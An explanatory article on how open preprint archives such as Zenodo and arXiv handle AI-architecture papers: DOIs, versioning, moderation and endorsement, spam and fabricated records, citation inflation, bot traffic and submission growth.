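# Open preprint archives such as Zenodo and the release of AI architectures outside closed laboratories

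## Preprints, archives and AI architectures

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. In peer review, a journal editor or conference programme committee sends a paper to a few specialists, who look for errors, ask for changes and recommend whether to accept it. Authors post preprints on archives, which are websites that store the papers and keep them publicly available. Archives usually rely on moderation, a lighter check that a submission is in scope and follows the rules.

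AI researchers use these archives to publish architectures. An architecture is the design of an AI system: its components, how they connect and what each one computes. University groups, company teams and people with no institutional post can all put one online, though the companies with the most capable AI systems keep most of their own designs secret. Zenodo, a general archive at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each upload a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent identifier that leads to the record and lets other people cite it. A DOI does not indicate quality, since a refereed article and an upload that only its author has read can have DOIs of the same form.

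### Why computing came to rely on preprints

Computer scientists submit most of their work to conferences rather than journals. The leading conferences take months to review papers and reject most of them, and a rejected paper has to be submitted elsewhere. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction about how this affects their publishing habits. Thirteen gave visibility as a reason to post early. Nine described preprinting as a norm of the field, and one of them had picked it up from her adviser without ever discussing it. Eleven complained about the quality or strictness of peer review and seven about the wait; one had spent two years on a paper that reviewers rejected after a minor revision. Priority also matters, because the date on a preprint shows who had a result first. One interviewee recalled two very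 similar papers that appeared two days apart on arXiv, the main archive for computing.

Ten of the 15 also worried about the lack of quality control, and one professor thought there was "a lot of garbage on arXiv". The sample is small, about half of it is PhD students, and the interviewees held strong views on peer review, so the counts are not a reliable measure of how common each motive is across the field. The interviews still show an incentive not to wait for review, since a researcher who waits risks losing credit for the work.

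Posting preprints is a fairly new habit in computing. In *Is preprint the future of science?*, Xie, Shen and Wang (2021) counted 2.8 million preprints from 1991 to 2020 in a Microsoft index of scholarly papers. The yearly number rose from about 3,000 in 1991 to 227,000 in 2019, yet about 95% of the computer science papers in their data were not preprints. Preprints reached readers 14 months earlier, on average, than the reviewed versions, and 41% eventually appeared in a journal or at a conference. Zhou and colleagues cite a much higher estimate, about 77%, for computer science papers on arXiv. The estimates differ partly because the lower one covers all fields and includes recent papers that had had little time to get through review. By either estimate, a substantial share of preprints are never published in a reviewed venue, and readers cannot tell from a new preprint's format whether it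 will be.

### arXiv, Zenodo and the code hosts

For decades physicists sent each other manuscripts by post, which was expensive. In 1991 Paul Ginsparg, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, launched an automated email server that distributed preprints in high-energy physics. It drew about 400 subscriptions in its first six months, according to Cartwright (2008), and by 1999, under the name arXiv, it was receiving almost 2,000 papers a month. It now holds more than three million papers in eight subject areas, including physics, mathematics, computer science and economics. Cornell University hosted arXiv until it became an independent nonprofit in 2026. Boboris (2026) announced $17.2 million from three philanthropic funders to support the move, intended partly for technical work on managing AI-generated content.

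arXiv organizes papers by subject category. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject look at each submission before it appears. They can move it to another category or decline it, but they do not peer-review it.

The European Commission wanted the research it funded to be openly available, but many researchers had nowhere to put their data. The Commission asked OpenAIRE, a European open-access project, for a catch-all repository, and CERN, a partner in the project, built it. CERN and OpenAIRE launched Zenodo on 8 May 2013 as the successor to the OpenAIRE Orphan Record Repository. Science Node's *CERN and OpenAIREplus launch new European research repository* (2013) quotes Lars Holm Nielsen, a software engineer on the project, as saying that large institutions already looked after their own researchers, while people at smaller ones often had no place to deposit their work.

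That purpose explains why Zenodo requires so little of an upload. It accepts work from every discipline and, according to the site's own description, *About Zenodo*, imposes no requirements on format, size, access restrictions or licence. In practice, OpenAIRE's *Zenodo* gives a standard limit of 50 GB and 100 files per record. A record may be a paper, a dataset, a program, a poster or a set of slides. Nielsen said at the launch that there was "minimal validation of what goes in there". Zenodo left selection to "communities", collections that any user can create and whose owners accept or reject submissions. Nielsen reported on the project's blog that Zenodo had almost 3 million records and 300,000 users by December 2022.

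If a paper is on arXiv, someone who knows the subject has at least looked at it. Being on Zenodo means much less, because the founders of the two archives had different purposes in mind.

Programmers usually keep code not in either archive but on GitHub, a hosting service where they can change it daily and track every change. Developers of AI models share finished models, and often datasets, on Hugging Face, a similar service for machine learning. These services are for people who want to run or modify the files, whereas an archive keeps a fixed version for the record. Since 2014, GitHub users have been able to send a copy of a project to Zenodo and get a DOI for it. *Celebrating our 10th anniversary!* (Nielsen, 2023) put Zenodo's share of the world's software DOIs at more than 85%.

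### What an AI release can contain

An AI system has several parts that can be released, though people often speak of releasing it as if it were one object. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners, sorts a model's contents into datasets, code and weights, and puts the architecture under code. For published designs, it helps to separate the architecture from both the code and the idea behind it, because an author can describe an architecture completely without writing a program, and can have an idea without working out the architecture.

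| Part of a release | What it is | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The principle behind a design | Let each word draw on the words before it |
| Architecture | The components, their connections and what each computes | The equations of every layer, and the sizes |
| Code | Programs that carry out the design | Software to train the model and to run it |
| Training recipe | The data, settings and procedure that turn an architecture into a working model | Which text, in what order, with what step size, for how long |
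| Data | The examples in the recipe | The text itself |
| Weights | The numbers the model has learned in training | Millions or billions of values |

Data is part of the training recipe, but it has its own row because a developer can explain the rest of the recipe and still withhold the data. Ordinary software has no close counterpart to this split, because its source code largely determines what it does. A trained model's code may be short and generic, and most of the model's behaviour comes from the weights, which depend on the data. Basdevant and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear whether the term "source code" should cover the dataset, the model or both.

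### A transformer layer on paper

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, shows how much a description can convey without an accompanying model. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which described the design and reported tests of it on machine translation. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes it in pseudocode, a notation halfway between mathematics and a program.

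A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The central operation is attention, by which the vector for one token takes in information from others. Let $e$ be the vector of the current token and $e_t$ the vector of the $t$-th token in the surrounding text. The layer computes a query $q$ for the current token, and a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ for each token in the context:

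$$q = W_q e + b_q, \qquad k_t = W_k e_t + b_k, \qquad v_t = W_v e_t + b_v$$

It then compares the query with every key, turns the results into shares $\alpha_t$ that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \tilde{v} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A full layer runs several such operations in parallel, combines their outputs, adds the result to its input and passes the sum through a small two-step network. A model stacks many of these layers.

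A programmer could implement this description directly, but it doesn't give the values of the matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ or the vectors $b_q$, $b_k$ and $b_v$. These are part of the weights, and the equations fix only their dimensions. Two layers with the same architecture can therefore attend to different tokens. In a simple example, each vector is a single number, the context holds two tokens with values 1 and 2, and the current token is the second. $W_q$ and $W_v$ are 1, and the $b$ terms are zero. If $W_k$ is 1, the layer gives 88% of its attention to the second token and outputs 1.88. If $W_k$ is −1, it gives 88% to the first token and outputs 1.12.

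In a real model the blanks are numerous. With vectors of 1,000 numbers and the usual proportions between its parts, one layer has about 12 million of them. Training fills them in. The procedure that Phuong and Hutter give for a model of the GPT type starts from some initial weights $\theta$ and a dataset. It runs the model on the text, measures how little probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next (the loss), and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that loss:

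$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla \text{loss}(\theta)$$

Someone has to choose the step size $\eta$ and the number of passes through the data. The whole design, including training and use, fits in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode, compared with about 2,000 lines for one self-contained program in C. The pseudocode comes with no dataset or trained weights, so an implementation run with random starting weights would produce random text.

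*An Introduction to Transformers* (Turner, 2023) stops even earlier, describing the architecture precisely but leaving out training because it "is rather standard". That omission is reasonable for a design that thousands of people have trained. It is harder to justify for a new architecture, because nobody yet knows whether the standard training procedure works for it.

Many published descriptions also give far less detail than 50 lines of exact pseudocode would. Phuong and Hutter complained that some papers of more than 100 pages describe the model itself in only a few lines of prose, and that they knew of no pseudocode published for any version of the transformer in the five years after it appeared. Experienced readers could usually guess the missing details.

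But a precise description of a design is not evidence that it works. The pseudocode paper deliberately contains no results. The evidence for the transformer came from experiments such as those of Vaswani and colleagues. Their trained model beat the best earlier systems on a standard English-to-German test by more than 2 points of BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. Some papers on open archives are blueprints, meaning descriptions of proposed architectures that their authors publish without a tested implementation. A blueprint may be exact or loose, and readers have no measurements for judging whether it is right.

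### Open weights, frontier laboratories and the decision to publish

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training recipe are public. With the weights and the code to run them, a user can operate the model, examine it and train it further on new examples, but may lack the recipe needed to rebuild it from scratch. A few developers publish nearly everything. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its Pythia models with 154 intermediate versions of each and tools to reconstruct the exact order of the training data. The Allen Institute for AI published the full datasets and training code for its OLMo models. Size also limits where a model can be released. A paper describing an architecture is small enough to email, but a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, nearly three times Zenodo's standard limit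 for a record.

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. They have the computing power and staff to test a design at full scale, and they choose how much to disclose. Most people who post on an archive lack the resources for such tests.

On Zenodo, the author decides whether to make a design public, within the site's rules. On arXiv, moderators can refuse a submission. In a company, management decides, and governments can attach conditions by law. Two kinds of evidence bear on the decision. Tests of a trained model can show whether the design does what its author claims. Evidence of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, is harder to gather because it requires judging what others already know and could build. An independent author can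 obtain a DOI without producing either kind of evidence, and companies usually don't have to publish any to keep a design secret.

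## How an upload becomes a citable paper and reaches readers

A programmer with no university post who has written a paper proposing a new architecture for language models can put it on Zenodo, where other people can find and cite it. Uploading can take a few minutes, and nobody has to approve the paper before it goes online.

### From the form to the DOI

The programmer opens an account, for instance with an existing login from GitHub or from ORCID, a registry that gives researchers personal identifiers, then drags the paper into a web form and describes it. Zenodo's help page *Create new upload* covers the main fields, including the type of work, title, publication date and creators. The programmer can pick names from ORCID and institutions from a similar registry, or type them in. Zenodo validates any ORCID identifier entered, but a typed name doesn't need one.

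The uploader also controls the publication date. The form defaults to the day they created the draft, but they can change it because the field is for the date a work first became public. Researchers often deposit an article years after a journal printed it.

Public files need a licence, as Harvard Medical School notes in its guide to the archive. The Creative Commons Attribution licence, for example, lets anyone redistribute and reuse a work if they credit the creator. But one publication from June 2026 has that licence next to a copyright notice forbidding any reproduction without written permission, so readers cannot tell which the author meant.

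The programmer can also restrict access to the files or set a later date for their release. The metadata, such as the title, authors and description, is always public, so a record can have a working DOI even when only the author can open the paper.

Zenodo registers the DOI only when the programmer presses "Publish" and confirms. A programmer who wants to print the DOI in the paper can reserve it earlier, but loses it by deleting the draft. To register the DOI, Zenodo sends the paper's metadata to DataCite, a non-profit organisation that registers DOIs for research material. DataCite indexes the metadata and adds its own timestamp. From then on the DOI leads to the record, and readers can cite the paper using a citation that Zenodo generates from the names, title and date the programmer entered.

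Software can carry out all of these steps, from upload to publication, through Zenodo's *REST API*, an interface for programs with the same functions as the web form. Universities can use it to deposit large collections, and anyone can use it to publish hundreds of papers in a week.

### Versions and GitHub releases

A new record gets two DOIs. One leads to the version just published, and the other represents all versions of the work. *What is DOI versioning?* gives the example of a program released as v1.0 and v1.1. The DOI for v1.0 ends in 60943, the DOI for v1.1 in 800648, and the DOI for the whole program in 705645. Zenodo leaves version numbers out of the DOIs and links the versions through the metadata, so search services can recognise that they belong together.

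The all-versions DOI always leads to the latest version. The Turing Way, a handbook on reproducible research, suggests using it to cite a work in general. For an architecture, the DOI of the specific version is usually better, because the author may correct an equation in the next version, and someone who built the earlier design needs to cite the description they used. Each new version is a separate record with its own files and metadata, as *Manage versions* explains, so the earlier files remain in place.

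Zenodo's link to GitHub automates this for code. Programmers mark finished versions of a program as releases. Once a programmer connects a GitHub project to Zenodo, Zenodo stores a copy of each new release and registers a version DOI for it. The copy remains available even if the owner later rewrites the project or deletes it from GitHub. A paper about an architecture and the code for it can each have a DOI, but neither DOI is evidence that the code implements the design in the paper.

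### Edits, deletions and tombstone pages

Since December 2025, the owner of a Zenodo record has been able to change its files or delete the record within 30 days of publication without asking the support team. OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who notices, a few days after publishing a dataset, that a file lacks some variables.

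Zenodo's help pages give two different limits for changing files, 45 days in *Create new upload* and 30 days in *Can I edit records after they have been published?*. According to the documentation of InvenioRDM, the open-source software on which Zenodo runs, both limits apply, because an owner has to unlock the files within 30 days and publish the changes within 45. This leaves at least 15 days to make the changes. Since April 2026, the editing form has shown owners how many days they have left (Guglielmetto-Chaleard, 2026, *Latest platform improvements and updates*).

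After that, Zenodo changes files only in what *Manage files* calls "duly justified cases", such as copyright infringement or the exposure of personal data. In all other cases, the owner must publish a new version. To delete an older record, the owner must submit a short justification for the support team to review. Owners can edit the metadata, including the title and authors, at any time, so the author list can change after other people have cited the paper.

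When a record is deleted, Zenodo leaves a tombstone page, a notice at the record's old address, so the DOI still leads to a page. The Swedish National Data Service recommends that such a page list who was responsible for the removal and where to send questions, in a form that both people and machines can read. Tombstones in InvenioRDM also include the policy under which the record was deleted.

arXiv is stricter. Its authors grant it a perpetual, irrevocable licence to distribute their papers, and they can add a corrected version but have little means of removing an earlier one. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, point out that this also covers the source files from which arXiv produces most of its papers, including comments that authors forgot to delete. On either archive, withdrawing a paper does nothing about the copies that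 other people have already downloaded.

### What the record proves

A Zenodo record mixes information from computers with information from the uploader, and the page displays both in much the same way.

| Part of the record | Where it comes from | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Files and checksums | The uploader sends the files and Zenodo computes the checksums | A downloaded copy is identical to the file on Zenodo |
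| Time of DOI registration | DataCite's servers | The record existed by then |
| Title, description and authors | The uploader, who can edit them at any time | The uploader makes these claims |
| Affiliations | The uploader | The uploader claims these links to institutions |
| Publication date and journal | The uploader | Nothing, without a check elsewhere |

A checksum is a short code that a computer derives from the contents of a file, and in practice any accidental change to the file changes the code. If a company describes the same architecture six months later, the programmer can use the checksum and the registration time as evidence that their description was online first. For recent records, the date may be off by up to 45 days, because the owner may have replaced the file after DataCite registered the DOI. An early date also doesn't prove that the work is original, since the programmer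 could have copied the design.

The deposit provides no evidence on whether the architecture works. A record also doesn't have to contain anything recognisable as research. One from January 2026 has "update" as both its title and its description, and a single name as its author. It has a DOI, and its page marks it as indexed in OpenAIRE.

Zenodo can trace each upload to a registered user, who need not be one of the listed authors, according to IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity that stores its reports there. *Session exposure incident (May 13–15, 2026)* (Tarocco, 2026) describes two days when the link between account and upload was unreliable because a configuration error gave some visitors another user's signed-in session. The error affected about 3,000 accounts, and one person accidentally published a record in someone else's name. Zenodo corrected that record and logged everyone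 out. Such an error is rare, and false records come much more often from the information that uploaders type in.

### Invented authors in journals that do not exist

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found a large set of such records after noticing that language models fall back on the same few names when asked to invent an expert. To measure this, they gave versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini sets of 30 prompts, such as a request for a short biography of a fictional marine biologist. One version of Claude produced the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers, and one version of Gemini produced Aris Thorne in 93%. The researchers then searched for these names on the web and on ResearchGate, a social network for scientists, where they collected 436 publication records.

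Two journal titles in this material, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, led Brzozowski and Chung to Zenodo. They searched the archive for those titles, not for any author, and found 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name, and their authors had deposited them with the publisher's DOI. The other 1,655 had Zenodo DOIs and named journals that Brzozowski and Chung could not find in Crossref, the main DOI registry for journals.

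Uploaders gave these papers publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite's timestamps show that 99% of the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026. Before then, one or two such records appeared each month. The researchers counted 991 in March and 666 in April, or about 25 a day, which suggests an automated process. The two counts add up to slightly more than the total, but the difference is too small to affect the pattern. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although nobody had searched for her name.

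The case for fabrication rests on the combination of wrong dates, journals missing from the registry, and no links to a publisher's version. The gap between the dates would prove little by itself, because anyone who deposits an old article creates the same gap. The case is strong for the set as a whole but weaker for any individual author, and Brzozowski and Chung concede that some of the names may belong to real researchers.

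The motive is unclear. Both journals have working websites, where they publish papers under other journals' registration numbers and assign DOIs that do not resolve. Brzozowski and Chung infer that somebody saw Zenodo as a way to get working DOIs.

The 1,655 records show that a program could publish fabricated papers on Zenodo at this rate for two months and get a valid DOI for each one. The study searched for only two titles, so it cannot show how common fabricated records are on Zenodo. The 1,655 make up less than 0.1% of the archive, which already had almost 3 million records at the end of 2022.

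### Harvesters, search engines and links

UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026) notes that people discover what repositories hold mainly through search engines and aggregators. Zenodo makes its records easy for these services to collect. It puts all metadata in the public domain and supports OAI-PMH, a standard protocol that lets other services regularly request new and changed records, a process known as harvesting. DataCite also passes citation information to scholarly aggregators.

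OpenAIRE runs one of these indexes and connects it to the European Commission's reporting system. According to OpenAIRE, a researcher with a Commission grant can link an upload to the grant, and the paper then appears in the project's reporting without further work. A listing in OpenAIRE therefore shows only that a record exists, as with the paper called "update".

Aggregators differ in which records they include. In May 2026 Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, listed none of the 1,655 records with invented authors. It may have filtered them out, or it may not have indexed them yet, because they were only a month or two old. All of them were in DataCite, where any other service could collect them.

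Authors also share their papers directly by emailing the DOI link or posting it on social media. Papers from new users may be harder to find in Zenodo's own search until staff have safelisted their accounts (marked them as not a source of spam), but readers with the DOI link don't need to search.

### Google Scholar and citation counts

Google Scholar matters more than most indexes because universities use it to judge researchers. It searches the web for documents that resemble academic papers, reads their reference lists and adds up each author's citations. In *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed staff at highly ranked universities and found that many consult it when evaluating scientists. The team also collected data on about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles to look for signs of manipulation.

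They then tested how easily someone could inflate a profile. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), the study's preprint, describes the procedure. The researchers invented a scientist and used ChatGPT to write 20 papers on fake news, with this person as an author. They tried to open accounts for the scientist on arXiv, Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate, and succeeded on all but arXiv. After they uploaded the papers to the other three sites, Google Scholar detected the references in them and credited the citations to the invented scientist.

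Some of the papers cited nonexistent works attributed to the same person. Google Scholar created entries for these works and counted the citations to them too. In a separate test, the team posed as a fictional author and bought 50 citations from a company that sells them.

The experiment showed that Google Scholar counted citations from unreviewed papers that the cited author had produced. It didn't include Zenodo, and Google may have changed its methods since. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas had used false papers to raise citation counts a decade earlier, in *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013). Language models have since made such papers much easier to produce.

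People have also used the method outside experiments. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025) describes clusters of apparently AI-generated papers on ResearchGate that cited one researcher far more than their subject could explain. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, checked her recent citations and found a fake article on SSRN, a preprint site owned by the publisher Elsevier. She and two colleagues traced it to a larger network whose makers had used language models to rephrase other people's research, according to The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*. Nobody has established who uploaded the papers. The researchers cited most in them deny any involvement and say they reported the articles to publishers, according to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*.

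That denial may be true, since anyone can cite anyone. An inflated count is therefore weak evidence of misconduct by the person who gains from it, and a high count is also weak evidence of influence. Even an honest author can end up with a misleading count. If the programmer uploads ten papers on the same architecture, each citing the others, and Google Scholar indexes them, the first paper has nine citations before anyone else has read it. For an untested design, it is more informative to read the citing papers and see whether anyone outside the author's circle has built it.

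### Crawlers and AI systems

Much of Zenodo's traffic comes from software. In *Planned improvements and support expectations*, Tarocco (2026) reported that the archive received about 180 requests per second on average in January 2026, or more than 15 million a day, and 250 or more per second at busy times. Zenodo had designed its infrastructure for the traffic of 2023. Tarocco blamed the increase partly on bots, AI harvesters and people using AI tools, and wrote that many of the automated systems ignored Zenodo's limits on request rates or tried to get around them.

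The staff added capacity, which helped for several months. The change behind the May session error was part of the same effort, since they had been adjusting how Zenodo stores copies of frequently requested images. By September the site was slow again. Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge (2026), in *Zenodo performance*, wrote on 15 September that searches were taking longer and that uploads and downloads sometimes failed. They concluded that adding capacity was "no longer sufficient" and described several other measures:

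- Zenodo is adjusting its rate limits and trying to identify where requests come from. It asks operators of crawlers to give their software a recognisable name and a contact address, and it may block heavy users that don't.
- It is preparing bulk files of metadata, so that large harvesters no longer have to query the live search system again and again.
- It is testing proof-of-work challenges, which make a visitor's browser do a small calculation before it gets a page. One visitor barely notices the cost, but it adds up for a program that requests millions of pages.

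The last measure could also block legitimate tools, including software for disabled readers, so Zenodo will apply it selectively, according to Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge. Zenodo wants machines to reuse its content, so it cannot treat all automated traffic as abusive.

Other archives have the same problem. In a 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, more than 90% of the 66 repositories that answered had trouble with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. Maltzan (2026) told developers in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits* that arXiv had put off raising its limits for automated users in May 2026 because of the load on its servers.

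Because of this traffic, AI systems may take in the programmer's paper soon after it goes online, whether or not a person ever reads it. A company may add it to a model's training data, or a chatbot may fetch it to answer a question. How often either happens is unclear, because Tarocco gives no separate figures for training, live searches and other automated visits.

The traffic also makes it harder to tell how many people have looked at a paper. *Usage Statistics Do Count*, by Ioannidis, Bigarella and colleagues, explains that Zenodo leaves known robots and double-clicks out of its counts of views and downloads. This works only for robots it can recognise. RePEc (2026), an index of economics papers, tried for a long time to correct its figures and gave up. It recorded more than 12 million abstract views in January 2026, called the record "doubtful" and now publishes the number with a disclaimer.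 It still trusted its download count, about 374,000 for the month. Since April 2026, Zenodo users have been able to sort search results by downloads, which gives uploaders a new reason to inflate that number.

### How many preprints later pass peer review

*How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) estimates that about 77% of the computer science preprints posted to arXiv from 2008 to 2017 were later published in reviewed journals or conferences. Of all the preprints, 65.7% were published under the same title and 11.4% under a different title and with other changes. A simple search for the original title is likely to miss the second group, which makes the publication rate look lower than it is.

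Nearly a quarter of the preprints remained unpublished. Reviewers had rejected some, and authors had never meant to submit others, such as reports by arXiv staff about the archive.

Pennekamp and colleagues still used the 77% figure in 2026, although the newest papers behind it are from 2017. Since then, arXiv has grown a great deal and language models have become able to write a plausible manuscript. The share may have fallen if a larger proportion of the new submissions is weak, or it may have held up because computing conferences have grown too.

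The figure is a poor guide to Zenodo, where no moderator looks at a blueprint before it appears and its author may not plan to submit it to a journal or conference. The figure also describes a group of papers, so it cannot show whether a particular one has been reviewed. A reader has to search for a reviewed version by title and author and then compare the two texts, because reviewers may have asked for changes to the claim the reader wants to rely on.

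## How archives screen submissions without peer review

Zenodo and arXiv both try to keep out spam and fabricated research, but at different points. Zenodo puts an upload online at once and mostly checks the account that sent it. arXiv holds a paper until a volunteer who knows the subject has looked at it. Neither archive checks whether the results are correct. A programmer with no university post can therefore expect to publish a new architecture on Zenodo, but may not get it onto arXiv.

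### Spam control on Zenodo

An automated system on Zenodo approves users, refers them for moderation or blocks them, sometimes after their uploads are online. According to *How does Zenodo deal with spam?*, the system uses simple rules, open data sources and machine-learning models trained on human-labelled content. Human moderators also review users and uploads, but they are not experts in the subjects they review, and Zenodo acknowledges that they cannot evaluate scientific quality.

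Zenodo may also keep a new account's records out of search engines and rank them lower in its own search results until it has safelisted the account. Users can't be safelisted in advance because the process starts with their first upload. Zenodo then safelists every user whose uploads pass a manual or automated spam check, according to *What are the criteria for a user to be safelisted?* The quality of the research doesn't affect the decision. If the programmer's paper is hard to find in its first days, the reason is probably that the account is new, not that Zenodo has judged the architecture.

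Zenodo leaves expert judgement to communities, which any user can create and run. A group of machine-learning researchers could run one and accept only papers they had read, but an author can also set one up and accept their own work. A community's name on a record is therefore useful only to readers who check who runs the community.

### What Zenodo refuses, and its rule on AI

Zenodo refuses material with no clear link to research, such as diaries, manifestos, product listings and CVs. It also refuses records that contain only an abstract, journals with invented editorial boards, and bulk uploads from publishers who want to avoid paying for DOIs. The full list, in *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, covers the records with invented authors that Brzozowski and Chung found. The people who uploaded those records still obtained DOIs for two months, so Zenodo can be slow to act on an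 obvious breach.

Zenodo may remove disputed claims or add links to peer reviews, but it is reluctant to do so because research can include speculative ideas that later prove wrong. An author does not break Zenodo's rules just by posting an architecture that doesn't work.

The rule on generative AI is stricter. Authors must have carried out the research behind a deposit themselves, and may use AI as a tool but not as the source of the research. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* permits AI for editing, translation, coding, data analysis and literature searches, provided the author checks the output. Authors may not prompt a model and upload its answer as a paper, present synthetic data as real measurements, or list an AI tool as an author. Zenodo expects them to disclose substantial AI use in the record's description, but it does not remove a record merely because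 they failed to. The policy gives these signs that a deposit may lack human research:

- The core ideas or findings come from AI output and not from the uploader's own research or reading.
- The text has faults typical of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or contradictions.
- The author presents speculative or theoretical claims as established findings, without empirical evidence, peer review or earlier publication in a recognised venue.

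The third sign could apply to some blueprints. An author who writes that a design should reduce memory use is making a proposal, but a moderator has grounds to ask for evidence if the author says an unbuilt design does reduce it.

The first sign is harder to apply because moderators cannot see where an idea came from, and people who do not know the field may be unable to tell a real contribution from a fluent imitation. The second sign is probably the easiest to enforce in practice, since moderators can check whether references exist without knowing anything about neural networks.

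### Endorsement and moderation on arXiv

A first-time author on arXiv needs an endorsement. Until January 2026, an email address at a recognised university or research institute was usually enough to get one. Since 21 January, newcomers have needed the support of an established arXiv author in the same field, though people who have already posted in that section are exempt. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv may endorse an account automatically, but only if its owner has an institutional address and has claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

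An arXiv endorser must have written a certain number of papers in the field that were submitted between three months and five years ago. arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or see the paper. They should refuse if the author lacks basic knowledge of the field or the work has no connection with current research, but they need not read the paper closely or check that it is correct. A PhD student can ask an adviser, but a programmer without academic contacts would have to approach a stranger, perhaps someone whose work the paper cites. arXiv discourages authors from emailing many potential endorsers.

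An independent researcher objected to arXiv's endorsement requirement in *Open Letter* (2026), published on Zenodo. The researcher reports writing to arXiv in January 2026 that endorsement puts some groups at a disadvantage, and suggesting a provisional route with an internal review. They also report disclosing a disability and asking for an accommodation. By their account, arXiv did not address the substance of the critique and replied that "we cannot make exceptions".

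arXiv's general case for endorsement is that it keeps submissions relevant at much lower cost than peer review, and that people without an endorser can still use their own websites or submit to journals. The letter is one party's version of a dispute, but the unequal access it complains of follows from the rule itself, because an endorsement depends partly on whom an author knows.

An endorsed paper then goes to the moderators, who can decline it for poor presentation, lack of originality or significance, or lack of substantive research. arXiv includes course projects and research proposals in the last category. A blueprint could also fall into it, since its author proposes a design and leaves the experiments for later.

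Since late 2025, arXiv has also expected computer science review articles and position papers to be peer-reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before they are uploaded, and it asks for proof, The Decoder reported. A review article summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. Neither had ever been an official content type on arXiv, but moderators had accepted them at their discretion. Many of the recent reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write".

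Ordinary research papers don't need peer review, so an author who has tested an architecture can still post it. If a paper only argues for an untested architecture, a moderator may class it as a position paper, which does need review.

SocArXiv, a social science archive, stopped taking new submissions on AI topics for about three months from November 2025, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). The pause covered papers that proposed AI models, with case-by-case exceptions for some empirical research on AI in society. It was meant to relieve moderators, give SocArXiv time to write a policy and encourage people to send AI papers elsewhere. Zenodo is an obvious alternative, so stricter rules at one archive may move some papers to another.

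### Submission growth and the monthly limit

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The most recent of these months also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October 2026, each submitter may send two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris described the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Rejected papers count towards it, because they take up moderators' time too, and a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, The Insider reported.

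Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, studied when the growth changed and in which fields. He used only submission counts and metadata, and made no attempt to detect AI-written text. In simplified form, his model of the number of submissions $N$ at time $t$ is:

$$\ln N(t) = a + bt + \sum_j c_j \max(0,\,t-\tau_j) + \text{season} + \text{weekdays}$$

Without the sum, submissions would grow by the same percentage every year, apart from seasonal patterns and the number of weekdays in a month. Each $\tau_j$ is a date when the growth rate changes, and $c_j$ is the size of the change. Contaldi fixed two such dates to allow for the pandemic, then tried every month as a possible further break. He chose the number of breaks using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls when a model fits better and rises with each added parameter.

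The best version had one break in mid-2022 and another between December 2025 and February 2026. Adding the second break lowered the score by 41, or by 25 after correcting for the similarity between neighbouring months. A fall of more than 10 usually counts as strong evidence for an added break. The 2022 break is less certain because Contaldi could not separate it from the recovery after the pandemic.

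The number of papers outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year until November 2025, then ran 17% above that trend until September 2026. Mathematics grew most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. arXiv's categories for AI and language processing, where authors would list many new architectures, continued on their earlier trends in 2026. The AI category had already been growing by about 47% a year. New AI architectures therefore contributed to the long-term increase but do not explain the sudden rise in 2026.

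The AI result is less clear for two reasons. The Insider reported that the AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while Contaldi's growth rates imply that it roughly doubled. Contaldi included every paper listed in the category, even those that belonged mainly to another, which may account for some of the difference. The new rule on reviews and position papers could also have hidden a break in the AI categories, because his category counts cover only papers that arXiv posted.

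Contaldi attributes the 2026 break to AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Several came out in late 2025, and submissions rose most in fields where researchers work mainly by reasoning and writing. Single-author papers increased by about 70% in mathematics and condensed matter physics, but much less in experimental particle physics, where large teams collect the data.

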